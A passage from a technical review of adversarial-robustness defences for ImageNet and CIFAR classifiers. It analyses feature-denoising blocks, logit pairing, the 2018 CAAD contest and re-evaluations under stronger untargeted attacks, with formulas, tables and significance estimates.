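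Qwen 3.6 Plus combined an attack like that of TRADES with the loss

$$L = \mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}} + w\,\mathrm{CE}_{\text{adv}} + 6w\,\mathrm{KL}, \qquad w = 1-p_{\text{adv}}$$

where CE is cross-entropy, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for the clean and attacked images, and p_adv is the probability of the true class on the attacked image. An image that the network still classifies with 90% confidence under attack gets a weight of 0.1, and one at 20% gets 0.8.

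This method did best of the five on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and worst on MNIST. The reviewers concluded that the weighting helps on harder problems but makes training unstable on easy ones. This may be because a network soon becomes confident on most attacked digits, and the two terms that train for robustness then almost vanish.

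## The denoising block and its authors' experiments

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, each a grid of numbers recording how strongly one channel responds at each position. Xie and colleagues noticed that these maps look noisy when the image is adversarial. They gave a ResNet-50 with ordinary training a photograph of a digital clock, first clean and then after an attack at ε = 16/255 that made the network classify it as a space heater. In a map from the middle of the network, the strong responses to the clean photograph lay mostly on the clock. After the attack they spread over the background too. Other photographs showed the same pattern, which suggested putting filters inside the network.

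### Measuring the noise

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, had already measured how a change to an image grows on its way through one fixed network, Inception v3. If f_l(x) is the list of all features in layer l for the clean image x, and x′ is the altered image, the relative change is

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x') - f_l(x)\|_1}{\|f_l(x)\|_1}$$

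where the bars add up absolute values. They averaged this over 30 attacked images at ε = 16/255. The change grew from layer to layer, and at the top it was far larger than the change that random noise caused.

They then trained a separate network to restore the pixels before classification. It removed about 62% of the pixel change, but accuracy barely changed (14.4% before, 13.8% after) because the remainder grew again in the later layers. A second denoiser, trained to bring the classifier's final scores close to those for the clean image, raised accuracy to 69.2%, even though its output images were further from the clean originals than the attacked images were. The attacks in these tests targeted only the classifier, not the denoiser. These results suggest that the harm depends more on how the later layers respond to the noise than on the amount of noise.

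Comparing noise between two networks is even harder. Xie and colleagues admit that feature noise is easy to see but difficult to measure, because adding a denoising block changes the size of all the features in a network. Suppose an attack changes a layer's features by 5 in total and the clean features add up to 10, so E, the ratio of the two, is 0.5. A second, otherwise identical network could add a constant to every feature, raising the clean total to 50, and subtract it again in the next layer. E would fall to 0.1 with no change in any prediction.

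The direct evidence that the blocks remove noise is a set of pictures of feature maps from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, taken just before and just after the filter. The maps show less background activity after the filter, but this is expected because a smoothing filter makes almost any map look smoother. Xie and Yuille also measured larger feature means and variances on attacked images. Those measurements support the observation that attacks add noise to feature maps, but not that the block removes it, so the case for the block has to rest on accuracy.

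### Inside the block

A ResNet-152 has four stages, named res2 to res5. For a 224×224 photograph, res2 produces 56×56 positions with 256 channels each. Every later stage halves the height and width and doubles the channels, so res5 produces 7×7 positions with 2,048 channels each. Xie and colleagues placed one denoising block at the end of each stage and trained the whole network, including the blocks, on attacked images.

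Write x_i for the list of channel values at position i. The block works in three steps:

1. The denoising operation computes a filtered version y_i from the features at position i and at other positions.
2. A 1×1 convolution multiplies y_i by a matrix W of learned weights, which is the same at every position.
3. The block adds the result to its input.

$$z_i = x_i + W y_i$$

The design comes from *Non-local Neural Networks* by Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2017), who used such blocks to relate distant parts of a video and did not study attacks. They point out that if W starts at zero, the block does nothing at first, so adding it to a trained network does not disrupt the network.

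Because of step 3, the block cannot simply delete noise. Suppose a feature consists of signal 1 and noise 1, and the filter keeps the signal and cuts the noise to 0.2. If W leaves the filtered feature unchanged, the output has signal 2 and noise 1.2. The noise has increased, but the ratio of noise to signal has fallen from 1 to 0.6.

W can also have negative entries, so training can make the block subtract the filtered features. That would emphasise whatever stands out from its surroundings, which is the opposite of denoising. The name "denoising block" reflects what its designers intended, and a trained block may well do something else.

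### The filters

The main filter, non-local means, is a classical method for cleaning up photographs. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels anywhere in the image whose surroundings look similar. In a picture of a brick wall, for example, many patches are nearly the same apart from their noise, and averaging them cancels much of it. Buades, Coll and Morel (2011) give the weight of pixel q in the average for pixel p as

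$$w(p,q) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(d^2 - 2\sigma^2,\,0)}{h^2}\right)$$

Here d² is the mean squared difference between the patches around the two pixels, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and h sets how quickly the weight falls. The formula subtracts 2σ² because noise alone would make two otherwise identical patches differ by about that much.

Xie and colleagues apply the same idea to features. They compare single positions instead of patches, and measure similarity with a product instead of a distance:

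$$y_i = \frac{1}{\mathcal{C}(x)}\sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

The sum covers every position in the map. They tried two choices of the weight f and the normaliser C:

$$\text{Gaussian:}\quad f = e^{\theta(x_i)^\top \phi(x_j)/\sqrt d},\quad \mathcal{C} = \sum_j f(x_i,x_j)$$

$$\text{Dot product:}\quad f = x_i^\top x_j,\quad \mathcal{C} = N$$

In the Gaussian form, θ and φ are two additional 1×1 convolutions with their own parameters, called embeddings, and d is the number of channels. Dividing by C makes the weights sum to 1. In the dot-product form, N is the number of positions, the weights need not sum to 1, and the filter has no parameters.

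The Gaussian weights are computed with a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. As Wang and colleagues explain, this makes the operation a form of self-attention, the computation at the core of transformers. For each position, the operation scores the relevance of every other position and takes an average weighted by those scores. Unlike a transformer, which averages a learned transformation of the features, the denoising operation averages the features themselves, so each output channel is a filtered version of the same input channel.

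The other three filters are local and look only at a window Ω(i) around position i, which was 3×3 in the experiments:

$$\text{Bilateral:}\quad y_i = \frac{1}{\mathcal{C}(x)}\sum_{j\in\Omega(i)} f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j$$

$$\text{Mean:}\quad y_i = \frac{1}{|\Omega(i)|}\sum_{j\in\Omega(i)} x_j \qquad\quad \text{Median:}\quad y_i = \mathrm{median}\{x_j : j\in\Omega(i)\}$$

The bilateral filter uses the same two kinds of weight as before. The mean filter weights all positions in the window equally. The median filter takes the middle value in each channel separately, so one extreme value has no influence on it.

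A map with three positions and two channels can show how they differ. Its features are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the third as the outlier, and the embeddings are left out. With d = 2, the Gaussian weight is e^(1/√2), or about 2.03, between two equal features and e^0 = 1 between two different ones. The first position's average is therefore 40% itself, 40% the second position and 20% the outlier, which gives (0.80, 0.20). The outlier's average is 50% itself and 25% each of the others, which gives about (0.50, 0.50).

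| Filter | Positions 1 and 2, input (1, 0) | Position 3, input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-local, Gaussian | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Non-local, dot product | (0.67, 0) | (0, 0.33) |
| Mean | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| Median | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

(If all three positions lie within one window, the bilateral filter gives the same results as the non-local one.)

The Gaussian filter pulls the outlier halfway toward the majority, but it also distorts the two good features. The median gives the right result if the outlier is noise, but if the outlier is a small object and the other two positions are background, the median erases the object. None of these filters can distinguish the two cases, which is a good reason to keep the original features through the addition in step 3 and to let training choose W.

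Averaging also works much better against random noise than against an attacker. If 100 positions share the same true value and have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, their average has an error of about 0.05. A white-box attacker knows the filter and can try to push all 100 values by 0.5 in the same direction. If that succeeds, the average is also off by 0.5. The filter therefore makes the attacker coordinate the changes, which may or may not be hard. The blocks presumably need adversarial training so that the network learns features that are difficult to shift together.

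### What the dot-product form computes

The dot-product filter has a second reading, which takes three lines of algebra. The weight x_iᵀx_j is a single number, so it can move to the other side of x_j:

$$y_i = \frac1N\sum_j (x_i^\top x_j)\,x_j = \frac1N\sum_j x_j\,(x_j^\top x_i) = \Big(\frac1N\sum_j x_j x_j^\top\Big)x_i = M x_i$$

M is the uncentred covariance matrix of the channels. Its entry for channels a and b is the average, over all positions, of the product of the two channels' values, without first subtracting their means. *Compact Generalized Non-local Network* (2018) likewise writes the dot-product operation as a product of three matrices. With the features as the N rows of a matrix X, the filter computes XXᵀX/N. The result is the same whether we first compute XXᵀ, which gives the similarities between positions, or XᵀX, which equals N times M.

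The filter multiplies every feature by M, and other positions affect the result only through their contribution to M. In the example, M has 2/3 and 1/3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the component in the common direction shrinks to two thirds of its size and the component in the rare direction shrinks to one third. In general, the filter gives more weight to combinations of channels that are strong and frequent across the image and weakens the rest.

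The filter removes an attacker's noise only if the noise is rare. A few stray activations barely affect M, so the filter shrinks them. But in the pictures that motivated the block, the noise covers large parts of the feature map. Noise that widespread contributes to M, so the filter preserves it along with the signal.

### Results under white-box attack

The table gives accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images under targeted attacks at ε = 16/255. The attacker computes gradients through the denoising blocks, and the longer attacks use steps of size 1. The third row shows the best version of the block, which uses Gaussian non-local filters.

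| Network | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-30 (%) | PGD-100 (%) | PGD-2000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 49.7 | 43.2 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 52.5 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks | 55.7 | 49.9 | 45.5 | 42.6 |

The blocks add between 3.2 and 3.8 points at every attack length. With 50,000 images, sampling error is only a few tenths of a point. Each figure seems to come from one training run, but Xie and Yuille's batch-size runs suggest that chance could plausibly produce a difference of 1.8 points, and the gain is nearly twice that. Xie and Yuille's fix to the normalisation statistics gained about as much without any new layers.

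Facebook AI's *New feature-level denoising model improves adversarial robustness* (2019) makes the better-known comparison, between the 55.7% accuracy under PGD-10 and a previous best of 27.9%, though it adds that the large-scale training system was important too. The 27.9% came from an Inception v3 network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a method from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) that penalises a network when its scores for a clean image and its attacked version differ.

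Xie and colleagues' own baselines split the 27.8-point rise into three parts. Moving from the older result to a plain ResNet-101 in the new training system accounts for 21.8 points, switching to ResNet-152 adds 2.8, and the denoising blocks add 3.2, or about 12% of the total.

Xie and Yuille later retrained logit pairing and confirmed how much the training system matters. With settings close to the original ones, a ResNet-101 reached 38.1% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 2.1% under PGD-2000. With the settings of the 128-GPU runs, a ResNet-152 reached 48.8% under PGD-10 and 23.0% under PGD-2000. Raising the number of attack steps in training from 10 to 30 made the most difference. It increased accuracy under PGD-2000 from 3.3% to 23.0%, almost six times the gain from the denoising blocks.

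### Is it the filter or the extra layers?

Adding four blocks of any kind makes a network larger, and larger networks are more robust. Xie and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-152 with four null blocks, which contain the 1×1 convolution and the addition but no filter. A null block has as many parameters as a block with a mean, median or dot-product filter. They also trained a ResNet-164, which is a ResNet-152 with four extra bottleneck blocks, the standard three-layer units of a ResNet.

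*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* tests six versions of the denoising block: one with a mean filter, one with a median filter, and two each with bilateral and non-local filters, using two kinds of weight. Under attacks of up to 100 steps, all six beat the plain network and the networks with null or bottleneck blocks. If the filters had no effect and chance alone ordered the eight networks with added blocks, the six with filters would take the top six places one time in 28. This is fairly good evidence that some of the gain comes from the filters, and it doesn't depend on any single run.

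The null block is a weaker control than one would expect from its parameter count. Its output is x_i + Wx_i, which is one matrix times the input. After res5, the network averages over all positions and multiplies by another matrix to get the class scores. Two consecutive matrix multiplications can be merged into one, so adding the null block there doesn't let the network compute anything new. Much the same applies after the other three stages, since the next stage begins with 1×1 convolutions. With the dot-product filter, the block computes x_i + WMx_i, where M changes from image to image. This is a new kind of computation for the network, whether or not it is considered denoising. Even the mean filter brings in information from neighbouring positions, which the null block does not.

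The bottleneck blocks are the better test, because they have non-linear units and a 3×3 convolution. If a stage has C channels, a null block has C² weights and a bottleneck block has

$$\frac{C^2}{4} + \frac{9C^2}{16} + \frac{C^2}{4} = \frac{17}{16}\,C^2$$

which is about 6% more. Over four stages this comes to 5.6 million weights for the null blocks and 5.9 million for the bottleneck blocks. The bottleneck blocks did help, but the parameter-free filters helped more with slightly fewer weights. At the rate of improvement that Xie and Yuille found for depth, twelve extra layers should add only about a quarter of a point.

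The best version, which uses the Gaussian filter, does have more parameters. It needs weights for θ and φ, which double the size of the block if they have half as many output channels as input channels, as in the design of Wang and colleagues. But it was only marginally better than the dot-product version, so the θ and φ embeddings contribute little. Wang and colleagues had also found that the choice between these two forms hardly matters for video.

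Two further runs took the block itself apart, using the Gaussian non-local filter.

| Version | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full block | 55.7 | 45.5 |
| No 1×1 convolution | 52.1 | 36.8 |
| No addition of the input | Training failed | Training failed |
| No block at all | 52.5 | 41.7 |

Without the 1×1 convolution, the network is 4.9 points less accurate under PGD-100 than one with no denoising blocks. Removing the convolution makes the filtered features enter every channel at full strength, and the network can no longer learn where to use them. Xie and colleagues conclude that denoising alone is not sufficient because it may also remove useful signal, so the network has to combine the filtered and original features properly.

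Without the addition, the training loss never fell. This is probably because the weights are nearly uniform early in training, so every position receives almost the same average over the whole map. Information about where things are would then disappear at the end of each stage, leaving little to learn from.

### The effect on clean accuracy

The blocks also raise the adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean images from 62.32% to 65.30%. A network that classifies more clean images correctly has more images it could still classify correctly under attack, so it helps to compare the share of clean accuracy each network keeps.

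| Attack | Plain ResNet-152: share of clean accuracy kept (%) | With four denoising blocks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| PGD-30 | 74.0 | 76.4 |
| PGD-100 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| PGD-2000 | 62.9 | 65.2 |

If the network with denoising blocks had kept the same share of its clean accuracy under PGD-2000 as the plain network did, its accuracy under attack would have been 41.1%. By this estimate, 1.9 points of the 3.4-point gain correspond to higher clean accuracy and 1.5 to greater resistance to the attack. Under PGD-10, the corresponding figures are 2.5 and 0.7 points.

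The remaining advantage, 2.3 points under PGD-2000, is small enough to be due to chance. If robust accuracy varies by about 0.65 points from run to run, the difference between two of these shares has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

The division should not be taken too literally, because the two gains may have the same cause. A network trained only on attacked images learns about clean ones indirectly, so anything that helps it fit the attacked images will probably raise accuracy on both. In Xie and Yuille's runs, increasing depth from 152 to 338 layers raised both accuracies, while the share of clean accuracy kept under attack stayed at about 68%.

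When the networks are trained on clean images, the blocks make little difference to accuracy. Xie and colleagues trained the plain ResNet-152 three times, and its accuracy varied by 0.09 points around 78.9%. The Gaussian non-local blocks raised accuracy by 0.17 points, the null blocks by 0.15 and the bottleneck blocks by 0.13, while the median filter lowered it by 0.12. The researchers take this as a sign that denoising blocks are especially useful against an attacker, since only adversarial images produce the noise.

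The non-local blocks may add robustness simply because they are an efficient way to enlarge a network that is underfitting. The same blocks improved a clean-trained ResNet-50 by 0.7 points, so they can help without any attacker, provided the network is small for its task. A ResNet-152 is large enough for clean ImageNet but, judging by the experiments on depth, too small for attacked images at ε = 16/255. The comparison with the bottleneck blocks suggests that non-local blocks are more efficient than ordinary layers, but this is a weaker claim than saying that they remove adversarial noise.

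### Transfer attacks

For a second set of tests, Xie and colleagues ran the five best attacks from a 2017 competition at ε = 32/255, twice the limit used in training. An image counted as correct only if the network classified all five attacked versions correctly.

| Network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Winning defence of 2017 | 0.04 |
| Plain ResNet-152 | 43.1 |
| With four null blocks | 44.1 |
| With four blocks, local filters | 43.6–44.4 |
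| With four blocks, non-local dot product | 46.2 |
| With four blocks, non-local Gaussian | 46.4 |
| With a non-local Gaussian block after every residual block | 49.5 |

The 2017 winner, Liao and colleagues' denoiser, cleans the pixels before classification. Its accuracy collapsed mainly because of two of the five attacks, and without those two it was 13.4%. A plain ResNet-152 with PGD training did far better, so most of the improvement again comes from the training.

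Under black-box attack, the local filters do not clearly beat the null block, although they did under white-box attack. If the filters removed noise from the features, they should help somewhat against both kinds of attack. A gain only against attackers who use the network's own gradients could mean that the filters make those gradients less useful. This is plausible for the median filter, since each output passes its gradient back to only one position in the window. But this is only a suspicion, because the differences are small and each network was probably trained only once.

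The non-local filters do better. The dot-product version beats the null block by 2.1 points with the same number of parameters. Gradient masking cannot explain this gain, since the attacks never used the network's gradients. The gain is also slightly larger than the 1.8 points that chance could plausibly produce, if the white-box estimate of run-to-run variation applies to these attacks too.

The 49.5% is harder to interpret because some of the 3.1-point improvement over four blocks may come from the network's size. This version has 50 denoising blocks, one for each residual block in the ResNet-152. To keep the computation manageable, Xie and colleagues compared each position with a reduced map that kept only the largest value from each 2×2 square, which cut the number of pairs to a quarter. The 1×1 convolutions alone add about 53 million weights to a network of roughly 60 million, and there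 was no control with 50 null blocks or 50 bottleneck blocks.

### The 2018 contest

The 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) tested the method against attacks that its designers had not seen. Teams submitted attacks and defences separately, and the organisers ran them against each other on a secret set of images similar to ImageNet. The perturbation limit was again 32/255, and a defence got credit for an image only if it classified it correctly under all 48 attacks. According to GeekPwn (2018), the hacking contest that hosted the competition, the team from Facebook AI Research and Johns Hopkins University won the defence track, ahead of TSAIL from Tsinghua University.

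The winning entry had 50.6% accuracy, the runner-up 40.8%, and the next three 8.6%, 3.6% and 0.6%. Scores fall this steeply partly because of the all-or-nothing rule. If each of 48 attacks fooled a defence on an independent random 10% of images, only 0.6% of the images would be classified correctly under all of them.

Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), whose entry placed third, describe their defence in *CAAD 2018*. It kept only the two most significant bits of each pixel value, added a little random noise, and classified the image with five publicly available networks, without any new training. Their own attack tended to make classifiers label images "jigsaw puzzle", so the defence used its second-ranked label whenever the first was "jigsaw puzzle". In their development tests, the defence kept 44.2% accuracy against the winning attack of 2017 and 42.0% against their own. Against all 48 attacks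 at once, it kept 8.6%.

They used public networks because they considered adversarial training on ImageNet "computationally impractical". Attackers could download the same networks, and Sharma and colleagues built their targeted attack on all five. Defences that relied on these networks therefore faced something close to a white-box attack. The winning team had trained its own network, which no attacker had.

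The attackers also had only 1,000 seconds to process 1,000 images on one GPU, which Sharma and colleagues say allowed at most ten steps against a group of networks. But when the attackers smoothed the gradient with a Gaussian filter before each step, their targeted attack's success rate against the 2017 denoiser rose from 0% to 62.9%. Smooth perturbations evidently get past a denoiser more easily, so any defence that relies on filtering may be vulnerable to them.

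The contest result doesn't show how much the block contributed to the ten-point lead, because nobody entered the same network without it. The entry combined non-local blocks after every residual block with a different architecture (ResNeXt-101, a relative of the ResNet with parallel groups of filters), slightly different training settings and a very large amount of computation. The plain ResNet-152's 43.1% in the five-attack test gives some indication of the block's contribution, but that test used different attacks and images.

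The winning entry was also less impressive under white-box attack. Xie and colleagues report that its accuracy at ε = 16/255 was 56.0% under PGD-10 and 40.4% under PGD-100. The PGD-100 accuracy is 5.1 points lower than for the ResNet-152 with only four denoising blocks, and 1.3 points lower than for the ResNet-152 with none.

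## Re-evaluations by other groups under stronger attacks

The 27.9% that Facebook AI quoted as the previous best on ImageNet came from adversarial logit pairing. Four months after that method appeared, another group used a longer attack to reduce the accuracy of a network trained with it to under 1%. The denoising networks hold up much better against longer attacks, but they lose most of their accuracy when the attacker can cause any wrong prediction instead of having to reach a random target class.

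### How logit pairing failed

Logits are the raw class scores that a network computes before it converts them to probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images and added a penalty for differences between the logits of each pair:

$$J+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(f(x_i),\,f(x'_i)\big)$$

Here J is the usual loss on a batch of m pairs, f gives the logits, x′ is the attacked version of x, D measures distance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training trains a network to classify both a clean picture of a dog and its attacked version as a dog. The penalty also trains it to treat the attacked picture as more similar to its own clean version than to a picture of another dog.

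On an Inception v3 network, the penalty raised accuracy at ε = 16/255 from 3.9% to 27.9%. Each figure is the lowest accuracy across eight kinds of targeted attack, but none took more than ten steps. The multi-step attacks changed each pixel value by at most 2 levels per step, so they could move it at most 20 levels within an allowed range 32 levels wide.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, raised the number of attack steps in the published evaluation code from 20 to 100, which significantly lowered accuracy. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. The network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6%. Under an untargeted attack, its accuracy was 0.1%. Their plots of the loss around individual images show a bumpier surface than an ordinary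 network's, which slowed PGD but did not stop it. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) extends this diagnosis to logit pairing in general.

Kannan and colleagues replied that the 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released. This is a weak defence, because the version that Xie and Yuille retrained with close to the published settings also collapsed under PGD-2000. Of the settings they then changed, only increasing the attack steps in training from 10 to 30 restored much of the robustness. This improvement barely showed under PGD-10, where accuracy rose only from 47.3% to 48.8%.

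Pairing adds little robustness. Under PGD-2000, the network trained with pairing had 23.0% accuracy, compared with 20.9% for one trained on the same mixture of clean and attacked images without pairing, and 39.2% for one trained on attacked images alone. When clean and attacked images had separate normalisation layers, adding the pairing penalty lowered accuracy from 38.3% to 35.3%.

Unlike logit pairing, the denoising networks lose little accuracy when the attack runs for more steps. Going from 100 steps to 2,000 lowers accuracy by 2.9 points for the ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks and by 2.5 for the plain one. But Engstrom and colleagues' second objection to logit pairing also applies to Xie and colleagues' work. The min-max objective calls for training on images that raise the loss on the true class, while the logit pairing group and Xie and colleagues both trained on images that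 lower the loss on a chosen wrong class. Both groups also used targeted attacks for their white-box tests, so their results are only weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who accepts any error.

### Untargeted attacks on the denoising networks

Qin and colleagues ran such a test in 2019, as part of their work on the local linearity regulariser. Their attack differs from the PGD attack of Xie and colleagues in several ways:

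- it raises the gap between the highest wrong score and the true class's score, where PGD normally works on the cross-entropy loss;
- it moves pixels with Adam, an optimiser that uses past gradients to adapt the step for each value, and ignores the plain sign rule;
- it takes 200 steps and cuts the step size tenfold after 100 steps and again after 150;
- it starts from 20 random points, and an image counts as robust only if all 20 attempts fail.

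For ε = 16/255, they attacked the two networks that Xie and colleagues had published, and for 4/255 they trained both kinds of network themselves. All the networks are ResNet-152s, tested on the first 1,000 images.

| ε | Network | PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy, untargeted attack (%) | Success of random-target attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Plain | 30 | 69.2 | 39.7 | 0.5 |
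| 4/255 | With denoising blocks | 30 | 69.7 | 38.9 | 0.4 |
| 4/255 | Local linearity | 2 | 72.7 | 47.0 | 0.4 |
| 16/255 | Plain | 30 | 64.1 | 6.3 | 40.0 |
| 16/255 | With denoising blocks | 30 | 66.8 | 7.5 | 38.0 |
| 16/255 | Local linearity | 10 | 51.2 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

(The last column gives the share of images for which the network predicted the attacker's target. An image that ends up in some third class counts as a failure for that attack, although the network is wrong.)

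The two published networks had kept 39.2% and 42.6% accuracy under PGD-2000 with random targets, but they kept 6.3% and 7.5% in this re-evaluation. The optimiser and the restarts probably explain some of the drop, but whether the attack is targeted matters most. With the same optimiser and number of restarts, the targeted attack made the plain network predict a randomly chosen class on 40% of images, while the untargeted attack made it misclassify about 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

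At ε = 4/255, attacks with random targets almost never worked, yet untargeted attacks lowered accuracy by 26 to 31 points, so a random-target test would have made all three networks look nearly perfect. This is roughly what happens when only a few wrong classes are within the attacker's reach. Suppose a network's scores for a photograph of a husky are 12 for husky, 10 for malamute and 1 for teapot. An attacker who can close a gap of up to 4 points can change the label to malamute but not to teapot. If 3 of the 999 wrong classes are within reach, an untargeted attack always succeeds on this image, while an attack with a random target succeeds 0.3% of the time.

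Even these untargeted results are upper limits on robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues also ran a targeted attack toward each wrong class, which lowered the accuracy of one PGD-trained network from 55.3% to 49.8%. They skipped this attack on ImageNet because running it for 1,000 classes would have taken up to several days on 50 GPUs.

### What 1,000 images can show

Does the block help under the untargeted attack? It is 1.2 points ahead at 16/255 and 0.8 points behind at 4/255. To judge gaps this small we need the sampling error. If a network's true accuracy is p and the test uses n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

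$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For p = 0.39 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.5 points. The difference between two such networks has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a gap would have to be about 4.3 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. Near 7%, the standard error is 0.8 points for one network and 1.1 for the difference, which lowers the threshold to about 2.2 points. Both observed gaps are well below these thresholds.

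This calculation treats the two tests as independent, although both networks were tested on the same 1,000 images. Strictly, the comparison should use only the images that one network got right and the other got wrong. At 16/255, the plain network got 63 images right and the denoising network 75. The gap of 12 would be statistically significant if both networks got at least 51 of the same images right. That is possible, since the images still classified correctly under such an attack are presumably the easiest ones. At 4/255, the counts are 397 and 389, and the gap would be significant only if both networks got at least 385 of the same images right, which is implausible for two networks trained separately.

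In the original comparison, by contrast, chance in the choice of images cannot explain the 3.4-point gain under PGD-2000. With 50,000 images and accuracy near 40%, the standard error is 0.2 points for each model and 0.3 for the difference between them, so the gain is about eleven standard errors.

However, testing on more images would only measure the gap between these two networks more precisely, not show whether another pair, trained from different random starting weights, would have the same gap. Neither group appears to have trained a matched pair more than once, so the variation between training runs is unmeasured. Xie and Yuille's batch-size runs suggest that single runs can differ by up to 1.8 points by chance, but that is a rough estimate for targeted attacks at ε = 16/255 and may not hold for untargeted attacks or a smaller ε.

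At 4/255, the 95% range for the denoising block's effect goes from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of 3.5, which barely includes the original gain of 3.4. In the same table, the local linearity regulariser beats the denoising network by 8.1 points, well beyond sampling error.

Qin and colleagues also replaced ReLU with softplus throughout the retrained networks and trained them at a quarter of the original ε. Both networks in the pair had the same changes, so the comparison is fair, but it tests the block in a new setting. The block should help less at 4/255 under either explanation of how it works. If it filters out noise, there is less noise to filter, and if it helps by enlarging a network that underfits, the easier task makes the underfitting milder. The absence of a visible gain therefore doesn't favour either explanation. It does make the block less interesting in practice, because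 4/255 has become the standard limit for L-infinity attacks on ImageNet.

At 16/255, both networks' robust accuracy is so close to zero that there is little room for a gap. The denoising network's relative lead is larger here than in the original test, at 19% (7.5 against 6.3) compared with 9% (42.6 against 39.2). However, the 95% range for the difference runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 3.4, which is consistent with the denoising block having no effect or raising robust accuracy by half.

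The test is some evidence against the suspicion that the denoising blocks work by gradient masking. If the blocks mainly interfered with PGD, an attack with a different loss, a different optimiser and 20 restarts should have hurt the denoising network more than the plain one. But it removed 89% of the denoising network's correct answers and 90% of the plain network's.

### The case for random targets

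Xie and colleagues followed earlier work in using targeted attacks, a lenient test. Kannan and colleagues had used them for all their ImageNet results, citing a recommendation by Athalye and colleagues, because ImageNet has many near-duplicate classes, such as similar breeds of dog. Keeping to this protocol let Xie and colleagues compare their results with earlier ones.

Engstrom and colleagues answer that the recommendation was about attacks, not about showing that a defence is secure. This seems right. The near-duplicate argument is a good reason to report targeted results alongside untargeted ones, but not to replace them.

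Near-duplicates also can't account for all of the weakness at 16/255. In the test by Qin and colleagues, the attacker made the network with denoising blocks output an arbitrarily chosen class for 38% of the images, and such a class is rarely a near-duplicate of the true one. Top-5 accuracy would help explain the rest. It counts an image as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest scores, so confusing two breeds doesn't count as an error. For logit pairing, Kannan and colleagues reported a top-5 accuracy of 55.4%, compared with a top-1 accuracy of 27.9%. Testing the plain and denoising networks with an attack that tries to push the true class out of the top five would show how much of the drop to 6–8% comes from harmless confusions between similar classes.

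The other reply concerns ε. Qin and colleagues suspect that attacks of 16/255 can change what a picture shows, but their evidence is a single photograph, attacked through their own regularised network, so we can't judge from it how common the problem is. If it is common, even a perfect classifier would fail on some of the attacked images, and 7.5% would be less damning than it sounds.

These replies defend the protocol and apply equally to the plain network and the denoising one, so they don't help decide whether the denoising block adds robustness.

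### Two other tests of the published network

Dong and colleagues included the denoising network in their benchmark of eight ImageNet models. Under untargeted white-box attacks of one step and of 20 steps, it was more accurate than the other seven. This looks like strong support until one sees what the others were:

| Model | Network | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Inception v3 | 78.0 |
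| JPEG compression of the input | Inception v3 | 77.3 |
| Random resizing and padding | Inception v3 | 77.0 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | Inception v3 | 73.5 |
| Feature denoising | ResNet-152 | 64.3 |
| Fewer bits per pixel value | Inception v3 | 61.8 |
| Random discretisation of the input | Inception v3 | 52.4 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | ResNet-50 | 49.0 |

Of the seven other models, one has no defence and four only alter the input before classifying it. Ensemble adversarial training uses examples from other networks and had already failed against many-step attacks. Logit pairing mixes clean images into its training. The denoising network is the only one trained purely on PGD examples, and it is also the deepest. The benchmark has no plain ResNet-152 with the same training, so its results can't separate the effect of the denoising block from the effects of training and depth.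 Dong and colleagues take the result as evidence for PGD-based adversarial training.

The ranking was different when attackers could only query the network and use its outputs. The two defences that randomise the input then did best in most cases. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the random predictions, which make it hard for the attacker to estimate a gradient. The lead is therefore probably due more to the weakness of the attacks than to the robustness of the defences.

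In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022) later tested the published denoising network with transfer attacks at ε = 16/255. They looked for adversarial examples that still work after small shifts, on the theory that these also transfer to other networks. At each step, their method finds the nearby shift that weakens the attack most, then improves the attack at that point. They built the untargeted examples on four ordinary networks at once.

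Three existing attacks had success rates of 44.1%, 45.0% and 44.2% against it, and the new method raised these by only 0.3 to 1.0 points. Against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained under a Euclidean limit, it added 12 to 17 points. (Some of the successes may be images that the denoising network gets wrong without any attack, since its clean error on ImageNet is about 35%.)

Qin, Fan and colleagues suggest that the improvement was small because the non-local blocks may smooth the decision boundary and because the network had trained at the same ε as the attack. Their follow-up supports the second reason. When they raised the attack ε to 20/255, their method added 2.4 points, up from 0.3. The network and its blocks were the same in both tests, so how the attack ε compares with the training ε evidently matters. The blocks may matter too, but they did not test a plain ResNet-152 trained at 16/255.

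### AutoAttack

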